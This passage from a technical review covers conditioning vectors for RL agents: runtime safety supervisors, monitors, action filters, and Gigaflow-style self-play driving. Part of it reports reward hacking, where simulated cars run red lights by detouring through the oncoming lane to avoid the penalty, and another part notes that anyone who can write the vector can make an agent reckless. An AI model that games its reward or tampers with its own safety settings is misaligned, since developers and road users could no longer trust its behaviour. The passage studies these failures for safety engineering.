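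In the maze, switching the setting at the alarm raised the median distance to the nearest ghost from 2.4 to 5.8 cells and cut collisions after the alarm from 6.1% to 1.7%. In the dungeon, deaths after the alarm fell from 8.4% to 2.3%, but the agent lost 9.6% of its remaining reward. Training kept the setting fixed throughout each episode, so the agent had never practised a mid-episode change.

Fumarola and Ruan don't say whether the 6.1% comes from the same network with the alarm ignored, which would be the natural comparison. In their results table, the cost rate after the alarm is 0.017 for MC-PPO and 0.061 for the agent that had the gains only in its training loss. If the 6.1% comes from that agent, the test compares two different networks, and some of the improvement may not come from the switch. The match between 6.1% and 0.061 could also be a coincidence, since cost in the maze includes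 near misses as well as collisions.

The same table gives 0.064 for ordinary PPO and 0.039 for PPO with a fixed cost limit, which has no setting to switch. A fixed limit therefore achieved much of the reduction without an alarm.

The reported percentages also leave out any collision that happened without an alarm. Fumarola and Ruan give neither the threshold nor the rate of false alarms, so readers can't tell how often the alarm misses a hazard or makes the agent cautious for no reason. Dividing by recent variation could also make the alarm less sensitive in dangerous places. A score of 0.3 becomes 6 when divided by the usual variation of 0.05, but only 2 when the agent has spent a while among ghosts and the variation has risen to 0.15.

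Ten steps may be too slow as well. If the vector moves in equal steps, the weight on cost doesn't overtake the weight on reward until the seventh step. A ghost 2.4 cells away that moves one cell per step could arrive before then. The operator could allow bigger steps towards caution than away from it, but that risks the abrupt changes the step limit is meant to prevent.

The supervisor also needs a rule for switching back. MC-PPO's cost critic takes the setting as an input too, so its predicted cost should fall as soon as the supervisor switches to the cautious setting, even if the ghost hasn't moved. A supervisor with a single threshold might then return to the seeking setting, which would raise the prediction and set off the alarm again.

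Hysteresis prevents this by using a lower threshold for switching back than for switching on. Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026), in *DUGM-R*, used it on a small delivery-style robot, where a separate recovery policy takes over when a risk score reaches 0.634 and returns control when the score falls to 0.317. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, such a gap guarantees a minimum time between switches. For agents that flip between a risky short route and a safe long one, *The Irrational Machine* (2025) adds smoothing the weights over time and committing to a route for a set number of steps. Fumarola and Ruan mention hysteresis as a remedy but report no test of it.

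### Alarms with the agent's own blind spots

MC-PPO's policy and its cost critic share the layers that process the observation, so an error in those layers can affect both. Suppose a new level contains pools of acid, and the shared layers represent acid as ordinary floor. The agent will walk into the acid, and the alarm will not go off because the critic will predict no cost.

There is some evidence that a policy's own outputs make a poor alarm. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested how well different signals predicted a collision within the next three actions, using six frozen agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, signals from the policies' action scores got between 0.30 and 0.67, while a simple distance calculation from depth cameras got between 0.76 and 0.83. However, nobody had trained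 the action scores to predict collisions, so a cost critic would probably do better, at least on familiar hazards.

Zhang and colleagues compared adjusting an agent's caution from the network's own predictions (an internal signal) with adjusting it from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle (an external signal). On the hardest boat courses, agents collided in 26.7% of runs with the internal signal, 20.0% with the distance signal, and 17% to 18% with caution fixed at a moderate level. The error margins are as large as ten percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. Indoor drones collided in 7.3% of runs with the internal signal and 5.2% with the distance signal, although fewer drones reached their goal with the distance signal.

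A separately trained monitor avoids some of the shared faults. Feng and colleagues froze their robot's policy, recorded 50,000 episodes of it in simulation, and trained a second network that shared no weights with the policy to predict collisions in the next four seconds. At the chosen threshold, this monitor detected 90% of the dangerous moments in validation data and raised a false alarm in 1.1% of the safe ones.

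With the monitor and the recovery policy added, collisions fell from 25.6% to 13.3% over 90 simulated runs, while runs that ended in a timeout rose from 5.6% to 10%. On a physical robot, collisions fell from five in 24 runs to one in 24, and timeouts rose from none to three. The physical results changed in the same direction as the simulated ones, but 24 runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect with much precision. The monitor also uses the same map as the policy, built from the same laser scanner, so a scanner failure would deprive both of that input.

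Giving the alarm information that the policy doesn't use can help further. In *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026), an alarm on a frozen network led to safer control in unfamiliar mazes when the alarm also received the positions of nearby obstacles. In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025), an outside gatekeeper simulates possible futures and switches cars between a "Hotshot" and a "Defensive" setting. The cars follow hand-written driving rules, so there is no trained network to have blind spots, but the gatekeeper can only predict hazards that its simulator contains.

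### Write access and lost signals

*Mood Swings* advertises changing an agent's behaviour by "writing three floats", meaning three numbers. This is also a security problem, because anyone who can write to the vector can choose how the agent behaves. Switching the maze agent from cautious to seeking, for example, makes collisions more than six times as common. The weights stay the same, so comparing them with a trusted copy would not reveal the change. An operator therefore needs to restrict and log changes to the vector as carefully as changes to the software.

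The settings may come from a program or from a person, as in *STAGE* (2026), where a human driver adjusts a self-driving car's style along a continuous scale. Either can make mistakes. If a program swaps the first two numbers, the cautious setting (1, 2, 0.3) becomes (2, 1, 0.3), which favours reward. Hard bounds, which keep each number within its permitted range, would stop a value far outside that range, such as a cost weight of 0, but would not catch the swap, because both settings are within the range.

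The signal can also disappear. If the vector then keeps its last value, an agent in the seeking setting goes on seeking. If the missing numbers become zeros, MC-PPO receives reward and cost weights that were not used in its training, and its behavior is unknown. A safer design switches to a tested default once a time limit passes.

*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes a full-size car that brakes when the camera stops sending pictures, the connection to the vehicle's controls fails or the policy produces invalid numbers. The policy can't override these checks. Braking is often a sensible default for a car, but stopping would be a bad default in the maze, where ghosts move towards the agent three-quarters of the time. The most cautious setting isn't always right either, as the boats showed.

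Another approach lets the setting choose only among options that the network has checked for safety. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system, built at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, that accepts a requested speed. The network scores a list of possible speeds for collisions, traffic lights and stop signs, and discards any speed that fails one of the three checks. It then picks the remaining speed closest to the request, or brakes to a stop if none remains.

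In simulation, the system followed requested speeds better than earlier systems did, with little or no loss of driving quality. But the safety scores come from the same network that plans the path, so they protect against a bad request but not against errors by the network itself.

### Filtering the action

An output filter doesn't need the setting as an input, because it checks only the resulting action. It can change an unsafe action or hand control to a backup controller, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) explains.

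Pham and colleagues built a filter for their navigation agents that uses depth cameras and a memory of where the agent got stuck. It blocks any forward step that would end within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, turns the agent towards a clear path and then returns control to the policy. In a simulator where obstacles stop the agent, the filter removed 62% to 98% of the steps that hit something and raised the share of runs in which agents reached their goals by 7 to 29 percentage points. Most of that gain came from freeing agents that would otherwise have kept pushing against the same wall.

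These agents had no conditioning vector, and an agent with a reckless setting might trigger the filter more often. To keep the agent from getting trapped, the filter lets flagged steps through after three vetoes in a row or twelve in an episode. At most 3% of the remaining collisions happened on such steps, but an agent that kept choosing dangerous actions would reach those limits more often.

If the developer has an accurate model of the environment, a filter can calculate the risk of every action in advance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a filter for an agent crossing slippery ground beside lava, with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001. The filtered agents fell into the lava only a few times during training, while an unfiltered agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. Such a model is much harder to obtain outside small simulated worlds.

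Simple fixed limits can matter more than a sophisticated alarm. The driving system in *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) has a supervisor that is meant to cut speed by 40% and disable lane changes when it detects a violation. It never detected one on the benchmark, so the alarm remains untested, and all of the supervisor's measured effect came from fixed limits on steering and throttle.

Some filters are adjustable too. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gives the filter a safety budget, which sets how much risk is allowed, and warns that very large budgets can lead to crashes. Anyone who can raise the budget can weaken the filter, so the operator has to protect the budget as well as the vector.

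## Apple's Gigaflow and its successors: one driving policy with many styles

Real drivers respond to the cars around them, so a simulator for training a driving policy needs traffic that does the same. Such traffic is hard to program by hand. Self-play avoids this by having one network control every road user in the simulator. Each one acts on its own observations, and the network learns from the experience of all of them, so the traffic improves as the network does.

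In plain self-play every driver behaves alike, so researchers at Apple gave each simulated road user its own conditioning vector. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting system, Gigaflow. The idea of changing the vector after training came from the Doom agent, and Vladlen Koltun worked on both projects.

### What each road user's vector contains

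Gigaflow's policy is π(a|W,S,A,C), where W is the road around the vehicle, S is the vehicle's own state, A is the other road users nearby, and C is the conditioning vector. Part of C describes the vehicle, and the rest holds its reward weights.

The vehicle part covers length (0.8 to 7 metres), width (0.8 to 3 metres), top speed, maximum acceleration, and how strongly the vehicle responds to throttle and steering. These numbers replace labels such as "truck" or "pedestrian", so a pedestrian is simulated as a very small, agile vehicle. *SHRED* (2026) points out that all of Gigaflow's road users move by the same equations, known as a bicycle model, so a simulated pedestrian can't step sideways.

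The reward weights cover reaching the goal, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, keeping to the lane, making progress, reversing, and crossing a stop line at a red light. The reward also includes a small penalty for time spent moving.

The training program draws new values for each road user at the start of each episode. It sets top speed by multiplying 20 metres per second (72 km/h) by a random factor between two-thirds and 1.5, which gives limits from 48 to 108 km/h. Half of the factors are below 1, so slow and fast vehicles are equally common. The collision weight varies enough to produce both very aggressive and very conservative drivers, and the lane weights vary so widely that a few drivers go against the traffic.

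The network receives the vector of the vehicle it is controlling but not those of the vehicles around it. It has to learn to drive safely without information such as whether an approaching car has a low weight on red lights.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also caused up to 5% of the agents to occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% to brake sharply for no reason. The training program discards these agents' experience, so they are hazards for the others, but the network does not learn to drive like them.

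Changing the vector after training visibly changes how the policy drives. Lowering the weight on red lights makes the policy more likely to run them. If the vector describes a compact car with a tight turning circle, the policy makes a U-turn where a larger vehicle would need a three-point turn.

### A trillion steps of practice

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, with up to 150 vehicles in each. A full training run takes more than a trillion steps and covers 1.6 billion km in under 10 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The reported cost is less than $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 for the full run. The policy is small, with about 3 million weights, and the critic is about the same size.

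Most of that driving is uneventful. The critic predicts its outcome almost exactly, so there is little to learn from it, and the program throws away about 80% of the steps before updating the network.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA has routes of 1 to 3 km with staged hazards, such as a pedestrian darting into the road. nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes of 8 to 14 seconds, reconstructed from recordings of real traffic. The policy beat the previous best results on all three, including those of systems built for a single benchmark.

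The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The developers reviewed every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided none of the 15 and only five of the 187. In most of the others, another road user, usually a pedestrian, already overlapped the policy's car when the scene began, or a simulated car swerved into the policy's car. These are the developers' own judgments, though they released videos of the incidents.

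The three benchmarks reward different driving. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as much as hitting a car, while nuPlan ignores red lights and penalises hard braking. According to the main text, a single policy drove in all three, but the text doesn't give the reward weights used in each, so the policy may have had a different setting, and therefore a different driving style, for each benchmark. The result shows only that one set of network weights was enough for all three.

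The nuPlan result is also less impressive than it looks. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple rule-based planner, which follows its lane and checks for collisions, scores above 92 out of 100 on a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, apparently the same scenes used for that result.

In Gigaflow's own simulator, cars averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents when every driver was set to put safety first, with less random noise and more frequent control. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police, but the two figures aren't really comparable. Every car in the simulation was driven by a copy of the same network with this safety-first setting, and none had to recognise anything with a camera.

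Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented Gigaflow in a peer-reviewed paper at ICML in 2025, and they acknowledge that all of the work took place in simulation. A later group trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where it hopes to deploy them. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the vector produced the intended range of styles in these policies, but that they fell short of Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax, partly because of faults in how they handled traffic rules.

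### Twelve numbers and one careful driver

The vector in Distelzweig and colleagues' version has ten numbers. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues use twelve in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), and they list the range for each and the "careful-driver" setting they chose for use after training.

| What the number controls | Range in training | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a collision | 0 to 3 | 3 |
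| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for running a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Penalty for speeding | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Penalty for harsh acceleration and jerks | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight on following the lane's direction | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Weight on staying near the lane's centre | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.0038 |
| Reward for forward progress | 0 to 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Penalty for reversing | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
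| Penalty for time taken | 0 to 0.00005 | 0.000025 |
| Distance at which the goal counts as reached | 2 to 12 m | 5 m |
| Margin added to the speed limit | 1 to 5 m/s | 5 m/s |

The last two numbers aren't reward weights. They change what counts as reaching the goal and what counts as speeding.

The careful driver has no penalty for speeding, and its speed limit includes the largest permitted margin. This limit is the highest speed the human driver reached in the original recording plus the margin, not the legal limit. The simulator also caps each car's speed, which may make the penalty redundant, but an operator shouldn't assume from the name "careful" that this setting keeps the car within legal speed limits.

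The name is also a poor guide to how much risk the driver will take. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. A collision subtracts the collision weight plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second, so the careful driver, with a weight of 3, loses 4 at 10 metres per second. Suppose a car must either enter a risky gap or miss its goal, and that a crash is penalised once and ends the trip. If the probability of a crash is p, the expected reward for entering the gap is (1 − p) − 4p, which is positive whenever p is below 20%. With a collision weight of 0, the car would accept any risk below 50%. It would rarely face this choice, because it can usually wait for a safer gap and lose almost no reward, but a high collision weight only penalises crashes and does not stop the car from risking one.

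Rowe and colleagues trained their policy in three stages. They first trained a small network like Gigaflow's, which receives the positions of cars and lanes as numbers. They then used it to teach a larger network that drives from rendered camera images and takes the same conditioning vector. Finally, to prepare the larger network for real photographs, they fine-tuned only the part that interprets images and froze the part that plans the path. In a simplified version of this last stage, the driving score was 18.5 with the planning part frozen and 15.8 when it was fine-tuned too.

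Rowe and colleagues tested the network on HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real streets. With the careful setting, it scored 38.5 on average, against 35.7 for a network of the same design trained to imitate human drivers. In the hardest scenes, where other cars drive most aggressively, it scored only 21.6 against 32.5. It tended to give way to those cars and get stuck, while the imitator often outran them. When the careful network did collide, its average speed was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitator. Rowe and colleagues report results only for the careful setting, so it isn't clear whether a bolder one would have got through the hardest scenes.

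### What caution costs

Distelzweig and colleagues defined aggressive, normal and cautious profiles for their ten-number vector and tested each in 1,000 crowded scenes. The other cars followed a standard formula for keeping a distance from the car ahead. The aggressive profile reached its goal most often but had the most collisions and the roughest ride. The cautious profile reached its goal least often and collided slightly more than the normal one. The researchers think that hesitating in dense traffic provokes dangerous situations that a more decisive driver would avoid.

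Caution can also make driving harder for everyone else, so a setting that works well for one car may work badly for a whole fleet. When the three profiles controlled the surrounding traffic instead, all five planners that Distelzweig and colleagues tested did worst among cautious cars. One rule-based planner scored 34.0 out of 100 in aggressive traffic but 16.5 in cautious traffic, because cars that kept yielding blocked its way.

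In parking, caution had the expected effect on collisions. *CoPark* (2026) gives results for three settings.

| Setting | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 89.1% | 8.7% |
| Default | 84.7% | 4.1% |
| Cautious | 75.3% | 2.0% |

Each step towards caution roughly halves the collisions, but the second step loses far more successes per collision prevented. In 1,000 attempts, moving from aggressive to default prevents 46 collisions and loses 44 successes, or about one success per collision prevented. Moving from default to cautious prevents another 21 collisions and loses another 94 successes, or about 4.5 per collision prevented.

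An operator can use these ratios to choose a setting. The aggressive setting makes sense only if a collision does less harm than one successful parking does good, which is hard to imagine with a real car. The cautious setting is the best of the three if a collision does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a success does good. But even the cautious setting ends in a collision in one attempt in 50, which is the lowest rate of the three and still far too high for everyday use.

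If no attempt counts as both a success and a collision, the share that end in neither rises from 2.2% with the aggressive setting to 11.2% with the default and 22.7% with the cautious one. Most of the cautious car's failures are therefore unfinished attempts rather than collisions. Failing to finish is probably safer in a parking space than in moving traffic, where an indecisive car can cause an accident. This may be why caution reduced collisions here but not in Distelzweig and colleagues' crowded scenes.

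### The price of an adjustable network

An operator who needs only one driving style might do better with a network that has no conditioning vector. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg directly compare networks with and without the vector. They call the loss in performance from using the vector the "diversity tax".

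They trained several kinds of network by self-play for 1.5 billion steps each, which took about nine hours on a single graphics processor, and repeated each run four times. One network had no conditioning vector. Another followed Gigaflow's approach and had three weights appended to its observation, which set the rewards for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They tested both on 10,000 new scenes from Waymo's recordings, with the same network controlling all 32 cars in each scene.

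| Network | Reached goal without a collision | Reached goal | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 99.29% | 99.64% | 0.87% |
| Gigaflow-style, three reward weights | 94.70% | 96.60% | 4.30% |
| Marvi and colleagues' own method | 99.41% | 99.72% | 1.13% |

The Gigaflow-style network failed more than seven times as often as the network without a vector (5.30% against 0.71%, first column). The gap is much larger than the variation between runs. Marvi and colleagues explain that a network with changing reward weights has to learn incompatible objectives.

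They also report a separate collision rate, which is harder to interpret. It is 1.92% for the network without a vector, but the other columns imply that at most 0.71% of cars collided. The rate must therefore be something other than the share of cars that collided, perhaps one that includes repeated collisions by the same car.

Gigaflow itself probably loses less performance by learning many styles, because it trained for more than 600 times as many steps as the networks in this comparison. After a billion steps, close to the total in this comparison, Gigaflow's cars could drive forward and avoid collisions but couldn't merge across several lanes, which they did reliably only after 100 billion steps. A network that has to learn many styles probably needs more training than one that learns a single style, so a short training run would exaggerate the difference in performance between them.

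The test also favours the network without a vector because copies of that network drive the cars around it. Distelzweig and colleagues found that self-play networks without a vector almost never caused collisions among their own copies, but caused them at least ten times as often among cars that followed the standard formula. Training for up to 100 billion steps didn't close that gap. Varied traffic during training is supposed to prevent this kind of overfitting, but a test among copies can't show whether it does.

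The result also depends on the setting used. Marvi and colleagues say they tested every conditioned network at a neutral setting, but they define neutral only for their own method. If the Gigaflow-style network received a low collision weight, for example, some of its extra collisions would be the intended effect of that weight.

Their own method suggests that a conditioning vector needn't make driving worse. The vector is a single number that gives each car a role. Half of the cars drive normally. The other half earn extra reward for making the network less certain about what their three nearest neighbours should do, so they seek out situations that the network handles badly. In the test, every car has the normal role. The network with the vector did slightly better than the one without it in Waymo's scenes (99.41% against 99.29%) and clearly better in scenes from another collection, Argoverse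 2 (82.39% against 78.03%).

However, its number only switches a car between driving normally and causing trouble, so an operator can't use it to choose a driving style. A vector that does offer such a choice probably reduces performance when training is short. In the earlier game-playing agents, the reduction was small or absent. Nobody seems to have measured it at Gigaflow's scale, which would require training a second network without the vector for a trillion steps.

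### Choosing which weights to train on

The conditioning vector is supposed to spare the developer from finding the right reward weights before training. Distelzweig and colleagues object that the developer must instead choose the distribution from which the training program draws the weights. They consider this one of Gigaflow's two practical drawbacks, along with the enormous amount of training.

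The developer makes twelve choices for a fixed reward with twelve adjustable numbers, but 36 for Rowe and colleagues' version, 24 to set the ends of the ranges and twelve for the careful driver. Those last twelve are much easier to get right, because the developer can try a new setting on the finished network in minutes, while every change to a fixed reward means training again.

The distribution is difficult to choose because it determines both which settings the operator can use later and what traffic the network practises against. Reckless drivers make useful traffic, but episodes in which the network learns to drive recklessly reduce the time it has to practise the careful style the operator will want.

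A network may get little training near the setting later chosen for it, as Rowe and colleagues' careful driver shows. Seven of the twelve numbers that define this driver are at one end of their range. Training draws each number independently and uniformly, so only about one set in ten million has all seven within a tenth of the range from those ends. The small network trained for 25 billion steps in episodes of at most 67 steps, which makes about 370 million sets, and only about 37 of them would have been that close to the careful driver.

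The network can learn what a high collision weight means from episodes in which the other numbers differ, so it doesn't need to train on every combination. The HUGSIM scores suggest that this worked reasonably well. But the one setting intended for use is in a corner of the range that training almost never sampled.

A developer can train the network more often on the important settings. Amazon did this for MC-PPO's named settings, and Sony did it for single styles. Marvi and colleagues went further by always training half of their cars at the exact setting used in the test, which may partly explain why their network avoids the performance loss. Gigaflow's inattentive drivers also separate the two purposes, because they make the traffic more dangerous without taking up any of the network's own training.

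## Driving faults that no setting repaired

If training never rewarded a behaviour, or rewarded the wrong version of it, there may be no setting that makes a frozen driving policy do it correctly. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, looked for such faults in policies they had trained using Gigaflow's approach, often by watching recordings of individual failures. They report the results in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a preprint from August 2026.

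### A policy trained for one city

Sisask and colleagues trained their network on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each episode lasted 20 to 40 seconds and had 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in a square 200 metres wide. The square also contained stationary vehicles, and pedestrians who followed fixed paths.

Two small networks each trained for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. The one examined most closely is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It has about 640,000 weights and trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 years for Gigaflow.

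Cars with a very low weight on leaving the road left it more often. The weight ranges from 0 to 1, and raising it above 0.25 made no further difference. Another number sets the car's preferred position in the lane, up to 30 cm either side of the centre, and the cars mostly kept close to it. In 49% of collisions, one of the cars had a collision weight below 0.1, although only about a fifth of pairs included such a car.

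Sisask and colleagues ran the benchmarks with a single setting, every reward weight at the top of its range, which makes the driver about as strict as the vector allows. On CARLA's standard test routes, the transformer scored 29 out of 100, while Gigaflow had scored 93.

### Traffic rules that emerged, and some that did not

The reward has no term for choosing the correct lane before a turn, letting pedestrians cross or obeying a stop sign. Sisask and colleagues built test scenes on the Tartu map to find out which of these rules the transformer had learned anyway.

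In 127 of the 128 scenes where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes in time. When turning left, though, it changed lanes only one to three seconds before the turn.

When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in only 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car gave way in 85%, usually by passing behind the pedestrian instead of stopping. In the other 15%, it drove across in front of them. The collision penalty probably explains this, because it discourages hitting pedestrians but does not encourage letting them go first.

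In another 63 scenes, two cars approached a junction or roundabout at speeds that would have made them collide, and the car on the side road faced a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the network and ran the scenes again, only one outcome changed. The cars had learned to avoid each other at junctions, apparently without using the stop lines.

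### Why no weight produces a stop at an empty junction

The missing stop-sign rule follows from the reward formula. Suppose a car reaches a stop sign with nobody else around. It can stop and then continue, or it can drive straight through. The difference in total reward is

w₁(r₁ˢᵗᵒᵖ − r₁ᵈʳⁱᵛᵉ) + … + wₙ(rₙˢᵗᵒᵖ − rₙᵈʳⁱᵛᵉ)

In either case the car hits nothing, stays on the road, runs no red lights and keeps to its lane. A gentle stop also stays below the acceleration at which the comfort penalty begins. Each of these bracketed terms is therefore about zero, so increasing its weight has almost no effect.

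The remaining reward is for moving, and its weight is fixed. The car receives 0.00025 for every tenth of a second it drives at 2.5 metres per second or faster, so it loses 0.0075 if it spends three seconds below that speed. Slowing down also delays all its later rewards, which then count for slightly less. These losses are tiny, but they make driving through the better choice at every setting.

When another car is approaching, stopping reduces the risk of a collision, and a higher collision weight makes that reduction count for more. The recordings fit this explanation. Of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, 62% happened when there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24% the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Sisask and colleagues tested only the strictest setting, so the claim that no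 other setting would help is based on the formula, not on an experiment.

They left the term out deliberately because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu. They would like to reward yielding, but haven't yet found a general way for a program to detect whether a car has yielded.

Gigaflow's policy almost never ran a stop sign in CARLA, and the paper is unclear about why. In the main text, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list a penalty for running stop signs, but in the appendix they describe it as applying only to red lights. A later system, *Pictura* (2026), extends Gigaflow's reward with a penalty for exceeding the lane's speed limit by more than 2 metres per second. An operator can make use of this penalty's weight only because the network was trained with it.

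### Around the red light through the oncoming lane

The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and the Tartu reward penalises a car for touching the line while it is red, rather than for entering the junction on red. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars moved into that lane, drove around the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty.

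Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this detour. The detour is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. The rest came from a mismatch between two definitions. CARLA counts a violation if the light turns red before the car is fully inside the junction, even if the car has already crossed the line.

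Raising the red-light weight doesn't stop the car from avoiding the red line by detouring through the oncoming lane. With every weight at its maximum, the penalty for crossing the red line is 1. The penalty for driving against the direction of a lane is about 0.025 per tenth of a second, so a detour with one second in the oncoming lane has a penalty of roughly 0.25. If the operator lowers the red-light weight to 0.1, crossing the line directly has a smaller penalty than the detour. Raising the weight back to 1 makes the detour's penalty a quarter of the penalty for crossing the line.

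The weight on the red-light penalty does not affect the choice between the detour and waiting, because a car that does either never touches the red line. Where the detour scores better than waiting, a heavier penalty only makes cars that would have run the light take the detour into the path of oncoming traffic instead. A higher weight on lane direction would lower the detour's score, but that weight was already at the top of its trained range.

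The detour can score higher than waiting only because reinforcement learning counts later rewards for less. In Gigaflow, each step of 0.3 seconds multiplies the value of future reward by 0.999. A ten-second wait reduces it by about 3%, but a two-minute wait would reduce it by about a third. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights to ten seconds or less during training, so that a driver with a positive weight on red lights would never gain by running them. The Tartu simulator has the same ten-second limit, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why Gigaflow's policy ran so few red lights with what seems to be a very similar reward.

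Rowe and colleagues went further and halted any simulated car that ran a red light, so the car could not finish its trip however low its red-light weight was. But this works only for what the simulator counts as a violation, so a car that found a loophole like Tartu's would not be halted.

### CounterPlay: trying another style just before the failure

Some failures disappear when the setting changes. In the September 2026 preprint *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues started with a reward-conditioned policy already trained for 100 billion steps, which they intended to deploy at one fixed setting, called normal. In the difficult half of their test scenes, the policy ran out of time in 23.1% of runs, usually because it kept giving way or got stuck in a deadlock, and caused a collision in 3.8%.

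Their method looks for a better style shortly before each failure and then trains the network to use it:

1. During ordinary self-play, the training program saves the state of the simulator every half second.
2. When a car fails, the program checks the critic's predictions of future reward over the preceding 0.5 to 6 seconds. It sets a threshold halfway between the highest prediction and the prediction at the failure, and goes back to the latest saved state that reaches it. If the prediction fell from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, the threshold is 0.5.
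3. From that state, the program replays the scene once with the original setting and once with each of five others: cautious, normal, aggressive and the two midpoints between them. The other cars keep their own settings and react to what happens. Each replay uses the same random numbers, so that a lucky draw doesn't look like a better style.
4. A retry counts as a success only if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision or leaving the road. It must also not cause any other vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so earlier than before. The program runs the best retry again with new random numbers and discards it if it fails.
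5. The program trains the network to behave under the normal setting as it did under the successful one.

The last step adds a term to the usual training loss:

loss = PPO loss + 0.5 × KL( π_old(a|o, m*), π_new(a|o, m_normal) )

Here m* is the setting that rescued the scene, and KL is the same measure of difference as in MC-PPO's loss.

Wei and colleagues used a further billion training steps for this, 1% of the original training. They tested the result on the benchmark from Distelzweig and colleagues, with eight kinds of surrounding traffic. A run scores zero if the car misses its goal, causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane keeping. The table gives the average score in the difficult scenes and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the car caused a collision.

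| Network | Normal | Halfway | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 (3.75%) | 64.2 (4.03%) | 69.9 (4.38%) |
| More self-play | 58.7 (2.17%) | 64.7 (2.75%) | 69.5 (3.12%) |
| Trained to copy the aggressive style | 65.4 (4.46%) | 70.1 (4.62%) | 66.2 (5.08%) |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 (2.57%) | 73.6 (1.79%) | 73.6 (1.92%) |

At the normal setting, CounterPlay completed 45.9% of the runs in which the original network had run out of time, compared with 4.9% after the same amount of extra self-play. It failed in 4.9% of the runs that the original had completed, slightly more than the 3.7% for extra self-play.

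### Why change the weights if another setting works?

In the first row of the table, switching the original network from normal to aggressive raised its score by 11.3 points, more than the 8.1 points that CounterPlay added at the normal setting. This complicates the case for retraining, because the network could already avoid many of its timeouts, but the normal setting prevented it from doing so.

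A fixed setting applies everywhere, including in scenes where the car should wait. The aggressive setting raised the share of runs with an at-fault collision from 3.75% to 4.38%, while CounterPlay lowered it to 2.57% at the normal setting. Copying the aggressive style into the normal setting without search produced most of the score gain but also more collisions. Retrying failures without changing the style produced almost no gain, with a score of 59.8. The improvement came from using another style in the scenes where it helped.

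A supervisor could in principle do this with a frozen network by switching styles at the right moment, but recognising that moment is difficult. CounterPlay's search starts from a known failure, goes back in time and tries five styles. A car on the road can't do this, so Wei and colleagues used the search results to update the network's weights. They could perhaps also have used the successful retries to train a separate program to choose the setting for a frozen driving network, but they didn't test this.

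The retraining also changed what the settings do. The score improved at all three settings in the table, but the gap between the normal and aggressive settings shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0, and the halfway and aggressive settings now score the same. Wei and colleagues don't report how the retrained car drives at the cautious setting. An operator who had tested the original network's settings would have to test them all again.

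In 59% of the searches, no style gave an acceptable retry. Some of those failures may have been unavoidable from the chosen state, and avoiding others may require a skill the network lacks at every setting. The benchmark score also doesn't cover red lights or stop signs, so the gains don't show whether this method could repair faults like those in Tartu.

### Half an hour of human driving

Sisask and colleagues suggest using human driving data for rules that are hard to write as rewards. In the preprint *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested how much human data self-play needs. Their method, SPICED, has no conditioning vector, and its reward is only +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

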